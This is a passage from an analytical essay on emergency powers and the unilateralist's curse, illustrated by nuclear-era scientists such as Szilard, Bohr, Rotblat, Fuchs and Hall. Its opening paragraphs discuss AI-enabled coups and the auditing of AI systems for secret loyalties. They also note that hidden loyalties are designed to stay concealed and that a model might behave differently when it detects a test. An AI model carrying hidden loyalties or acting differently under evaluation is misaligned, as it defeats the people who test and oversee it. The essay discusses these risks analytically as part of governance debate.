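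Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, according to Forethought's summary of a report by Davidson and colleagues. They would also supply most of the evidence for an AI emergency and run the response to it. An emergency order that closed rival projects could give some of them the exclusive access to powerful AI that the report warns about. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

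Claims about an AI's abilities often rest on tests that outsiders cannot see. A developer may keep its results confidential for commercial reasons, and a government may fear that publishing them would teach criminals how to misuse the model. These reasons can be genuine, but someone with weak evidence can also use them to avoid scrutiny. The American government has still not published the evidence behind its June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

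An alleged AI threat is easier to check than most in one respect. Nobody could repeat the attack on Enrile's car, but evaluators with security clearance could repeat a test on the same model and report whether they got the same result without revealing the details. They would need to know that they had been given the right model, and a system might behave differently if it detected a test. Secret loyalties would be especially hard to find because whoever built them in would have designed them to stay hidden. A repeated test would also show only what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is or whether the government needs the powers it is asking for.

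### True warnings dismissed as pretexts

People who have seen false emergencies can become too suspicious of real ones. On 26 February 2020, days after Italy sealed off 11 northern towns, the philosopher Giorgio Agamben published an article calling the measures against COVID-19 irrational and unfounded, citing a reassuring statement from Italy's National Research Council. He suggested that governments could no longer use terrorism to justify exceptional powers and had found an ideal pretext in an invented epidemic. By the end of March, more than 12,000 people in Italy had died of the disease.

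Agamben was wrong about the danger of COVID-19 but right that some governments would exploit it, as Hungary's did. A leader's bad motives do not show that a danger is not real. Likewise, even if David Sacks is right that Anthropic's proposals are an attempt at regulatory capture, the company's models could still be as dangerous as it says.

False warnings also make later ones harder to believe. From late 2021 American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many people doubted the warnings because they remembered the faulty intelligence before the Iraq war, and French military intelligence thought Russia would lose too much by invading. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The Americans had published some of their intelligence in advance, so others could compare the predictions with what happened.

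AI developers and governments could announce, before a test, which results would lead them to seek a halt. This would make it harder for them to invent a reason afterwards, and harder for critics to dismiss a result that met the published standard. But it is difficult to judge whether a warning was accurate if it may have prevented what it predicted. Three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. No such film appeared, either because the disclosure stopped it or because the officials were mistaken.

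## Acting alone: the unilateralist's curse and the nuclear scientists

Leaders who fake an emergency want power, but people who sincerely want to protect everyone can also do great harm when each of them can act alone, because the person who acts is often the one who has misjudged the situation most badly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It would apply to a laboratory planning a pivotal act, and it applied to the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb.

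One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm and would give him something to hunt, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision alone was enough to cause this, however many of his neighbours would have advised against it.

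### How the curse works

Suppose *N* people can each carry out some act, and they all want what is best for everyone. The act's true value, *V*, is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each person estimates it with a random error. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a spread of *s*. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead.

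A single person holds back with probability *F*(−*V*/*s*), where *F* is the normal distribution function. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* people hold back is that number multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that someone acts is therefore:

1 − [*F*(−*V*/*s*)]^*N*

If a harmful act has *V* = −1 and *s* = 1, one person working alone would carry it out by mistake 16% of the time. If five people can act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The risk rises because there are more chances for someone to make a large mistake, even if nobody is more careless or selfish.

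If the five people vote and follow the majority, at least three must make the same mistake before the harmful act goes ahead, and the chance of that is only about 3%.

The curse also works in reverse. Suppose the act is good, with *V* = +1, but all five people must agree to it. Each agrees 84% of the time, so all five agree only 42% of the time.

| Rule for a group of five | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
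|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost always |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | Almost never | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as a real case of the bottom row, although permanent members often use it for national advantage rather than because they have misjudged the common good. The same arithmetic applies when several bodies must all approve a declaration of emergency.

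These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five people relied on the same faulty report, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful act would stay at 16%. The model also assumes that they share a goal. People with different goals may still do harm by acting alone, but the curse does not explain those cases.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people make this mistake. Their eight experiments had 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. People in each group shared a goal but had different information about whether an act would serve it. They usually acted too often, even when others might have known more. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more cautious when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This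 is mildly reassuring about catastrophes, though a decision in an experiment has much smaller consequences than a real one.

### Three ways to lift it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which holds that someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of achieving this.

The simplest remedy is deliberation. If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing it may resolve the disagreement. But they may not know who else is in a position to act. Sharing the evidence may itself be the dangerous act, as when scientists discover how to make a virus spread through the air. And some people will still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

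Another way is statistical correction. Experienced bidders at an auction know that the winner is often whoever has most overestimated the prize, so they bid less. Someone thinking of acting alone can likewise ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when good and bad acts are equally common and estimates are fairly unreliable. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. For four people, the higher threshold would cut the chance of the harmful act in the example from 50% to about 9%, and the good act would still go ahead 94% of the time.

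An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, extends this reasoning with the example of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others think the paper is harmful, so perhaps everyone should stay silent. But if everyone stays silent whatever they think, nobody can infer their opinions from their silence, and each scientist again has a reason to publish.

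Scientists can reduce the curse by acting at random with a suitable probability. If there are 15 scientists, and each one's impression is right 75% of the time, then a scientist who thinks the paper is good should publish it with a probability of about 15%. If the paper is in fact harmful, someone would publish it about 43% of the time under this rule, compared with 99% if they all simply trusted their own impressions. A majority vote would lead to publication only 2% of the time, so finding out what the others think helps far more than reasoning carefully in private.

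Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could make such calculations. Their third suggestion is deference, where people keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. People might follow existing laws or customs, hold a vote among everyone able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how that vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though few groups would agree to that.

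American microbiologists used both deliberation and deference in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

A vote raises the question of who should take part. People who think a technology is dangerous may never learn how to build it, so a vote among those who can build it will favour going ahead. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain nuclear fission, refused an invitation to work on the atomic bomb, so a poll of its builders would have left her out.

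### Whether the curse has been a blessing

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for the principle of conformity, because dissidents acting alone have often brought about what people now recognise as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access presumably thought that nobody should release the papers, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the papers. Including outsiders would justify Ellsberg's decision, but it would also let anyone who wants to act choose voters who would approve.

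In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded more frankly that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation" and offered several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent. Or humanity may have made a reckless bet on new ideas and been lucky.

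In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) thinks the concession should have gone further. He argues that pressure to conform is already strong, because societies punish dissenters with everything from prison to lost promotions, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

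Schindler and Tubman are poor counterexamples to the model because they were opposing people who did not share their goal. But Hornbein's advice to argue about specific harms is sound, since anyone who wants to stop something can invoke the curse. He is less convincing about dangerous technology. He says people widely understand the harm of sharing weapons technology, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. The history of the atomic bomb is a good test of this claim.

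Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong identifies three areas that lack such safeguards, where the curse matters most: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He put future AI in all three, where it largely remains while the AI Kill Switch Act is still only a bill.

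His argument also helps explain why people who acted alone look so good in hindsight. Most of them did things that others could later correct. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers would have found the mistake.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany in 1933 to escape the Nazis and soon began to worry about nuclear bombs, which nobody yet knew how to make. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

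In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the result might be a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

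On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a competing group in Paris. Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and said he would cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French group published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

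Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing by the middle of March, just as Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, urged Fermi not to publish. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the wish of the majority, one of the rules that Bostrom and colleagues later recommended. He asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

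When the French article appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, and a chain reaction depended on that number. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so they could prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately.

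The plan won more support than Szilard's earlier efforts. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group that had been working on the same subject promised to help. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible and thought it might be impossible to keep the results from military experts.

The French group replied on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late, because a press agency had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard answered that those results concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot-Curie cabled that he favoured publishing. He wrote in a letter later that month that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

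Weart found several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and they feared losing funding for research on it if rivals published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community wanted it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded Joliot-Curie's team.

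A US government history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, says self-censorship largely collapsed after the refusal. On 22 April the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was too high but made a chain reaction look very likely. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted the German authorities to the possibilities of uranium. The French group kept publishing until about September 1939, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*.

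Joliot-Curie's case fits the model well, because any one group could end the secrecy by publishing. His letter shows that he understood this. An agreement that left out one capable laboratory would have penalised those who kept it without protecting anyone. His silence probably would not have gained much time. Germany had excellent physicists, and Weart lists groups in Germany and the Soviet Union among those that soon worked out how to build a reactor.

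Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had begun and more physicists had accepted it. That spring Fermi found that carbon could slow neutrons enough for a reactor to work, but did not publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figures, if published, might have exposed Bothe's error. Some historians think the choice of heavy water owed more to cost, and that Germany would have failed to build a bomb in either case.

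In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### Bohr's warning

By 1944 the American and British governments were keeping the bomb secret from their Soviet ally. Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before and was now advising the project, thought this was a mistake. He wanted the two governments to tell Stalin about the bomb, without sharing technical details, and to propose international control of it before they used it. He expected the Soviet Union to find out anyway, and thought that discovering a hidden weapon would destroy trust and start an arms race.

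Bohr took his argument to the people who had the authority to act on it. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, put Bohr's views to President Roosevelt, and John Anderson, the British minister in charge of atomic research, was also sympathetic. But Winston Churchill quickly lost patience with Bohr when they met in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the proposal and agreed to investigate whether Bohr was leaking information to the Russians. Churchill told his scientific adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

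The suspicion was unfair. When the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa invited Bohr to Moscow that spring, Bohr showed the letter to the British authorities and cleared his reply with them. After the leaders refused, he did not go behind their backs.

Bohr's warning had no visible effect during the war. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recommended a direct approach to Moscow, but others in the government opposed it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own weapon even if the Allies had told him about theirs. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so Bohr's proposal would have given him little new information. But Bohr cared more about building trust, and nobody can say how much trust an early approach would have created.

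### Rotblat's resignation

The 2016 paper's examples include Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell no one. When war came, he feared that Germany would build one and confided in colleagues in England. Bostrom and colleagues write that he started the British bomb project on his own by doing so. This gives him too much credit, because a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940 did more to persuade the government.

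Rotblat joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought a bomb was justified only to deter Hitler from using one. In a 1985 essay, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The account relies on his memory of a conversation 41 years earlier. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, and he asked to leave.

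Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, but he showed that their evidence was false. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland and, as he later learned, did not survive the war. According to Rotblat, the colleagues he had talked to mostly wanted to stay until they knew whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

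Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944, and it tested its first bomb less than seven months later. His departure probably made no difference to the date. It might have mattered more if he had been able to explain it, since the other scientists had joined for much the same reason he had. He spent the next 60 years campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

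### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were also at Los Alamos in 1944, and neither knew that the other was a spy.

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British project in 1941 and soon contacted Soviet intelligence. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. In his 1950 confession, he said he had been completely confident in Soviet policy and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. He later doubted some Soviet policies. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

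Fuchs's colleagues were shocked. Peierls had recruited him and taken him in as a lodger. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, later called Fuchs the only physicist he knew who had truly changed history.

Hall, an American, arrived at Los Alamos at 18. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he and a friend approached the Soviets, and he began passing them information about the same bomb. He explained in 1997 that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, especially if a depression after the war brought dangerous people to power. He told almost nobody at the time. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but could not use its best evidence, which came from secretly decoded Soviet messages, and prosecutors never charged him. The public learned of his role only after the government released those messages in the 1990s.

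Many scientists at Los Alamos shared Hall's fear of a monopoly. After the bombing of Hiroshima, hundreds of them campaigned openly for international control. But almost none gave secrets to another country. If Hall had imagined his colleagues voting on whether to do so, he would surely have expected to lose.

The curse was very strong at Los Alamos because so many people knew something worth leaking. If 1,000 people could have leaked secrets and each had a one in 500 chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would leak was about 86%. At least two other people there, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, spied for the Soviet Union.

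The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, on 29 August 1949. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet project by at least 18 months. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which suggests that it would not have needed much longer without the spies. Other historians put the gain lower, because Soviet scientists rechecked what the spies told them and had to wait for enough uranium in any case.

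These estimates cover all the spies together. Fuchs knew more than Hall and described the bomb more fully, so Hall may have contributed mainly by confirming that the other reports were not a trick. His own effect could have ranged from almost nothing to a few months.

Fuchs and Hall thought they were serving humanity, and together they helped a second country get nuclear weapons a year or more sooner. This is enough to reject Hornbein's claim about weapons technology.

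### How far each act bound everyone else

All these scientists followed their own consciences, but they did not all take the same amount of choice away from other people.

| Act | Example | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Rotblat | Carry on without him |
| Warning | Bohr | Listen, or refuse |
| Withholding | Szilard | Make the discovery themselves and publish it |
| Leaking | Fuchs and Hall | Nothing that would take the secret back |

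Even if Rotblat had been wrong about the bomb, his leaving would have done little damage. One person's resignation stops a project only if nobody can replace that person, although a mass resignation would be much closer to a veto. Bohr's warning could succeed only if it convinced someone with the authority to act, so his error alone could not cause a disaster.

Withholding a discovery lies somewhere in between. Any other laboratory can end the secrecy, and the person who kept the secret can publish later. But until then, other people don't know there is a decision to make. If Szilard had been wrong about the danger, his plan might have delayed nuclear power or medical research, and nobody outside the agreement could have objected.

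A leak to a foreign government is the only one of the four that commits everyone immediately and permanently, so someone who leaks needs far better evidence than someone who resigns. Ellsberg's leak was also irreversible, but he gave it to the public, admitted what he had done and stood trial. This is close to what Gross asks of officials who break the law in an emergency. Hall gave his secrets to a dictatorship and did not explain himself for half a century, so the people he claimed to be protecting had no chance to judge him.

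### Why the outcome cannot settle whether Hall was right

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Hall suggested in old age that an American monopoly might have led to the bombing of China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and said that if he had helped to prevent this, he accepted the charge of changing history. His critics can answer that the Soviet bomb may have made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which began a war that killed millions. Both arguments depend on what would have happened if the Soviet Union had built the bomb two years later, which no evidence can show.

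Even a complete answer would not settle whether he was right to act. The 2013 version of the paper mentions a gambler who feels irrationally sure of a roll of the dice and happens to win, which does not make the bet sensible. Good outcomes are especially misleading with nuclear risks, because a very dangerous policy can still end well most of the time.

As an invented example, suppose that without the leak there was a 20% chance of a limited nuclear war. The leak halves that chance but adds a separate 5% chance of a war ten times as bad. If the limited war counts as 1 unit of harm, the leak triples the expected harm, from 0.2 to 0.6. Yet there is still about an 86% chance that neither war happens, in which case people looking back would see decades of peace and might credit the leak.

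It is fairer to judge Hall by what he knew, and could have found out, in October 1944. He was about 19 and had no special knowledge of Soviet policy, and he later admitted that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. He could have tried something milder, such as arguing with his colleagues or resigning, as Rotblat did two months later. He also knew that almost everyone else with the same secrets was keeping them, which should have made him ask what they had seen that he had not. His decision is hard to defend on these grounds, and proof that it had prevented a war would not make his judgment any better.
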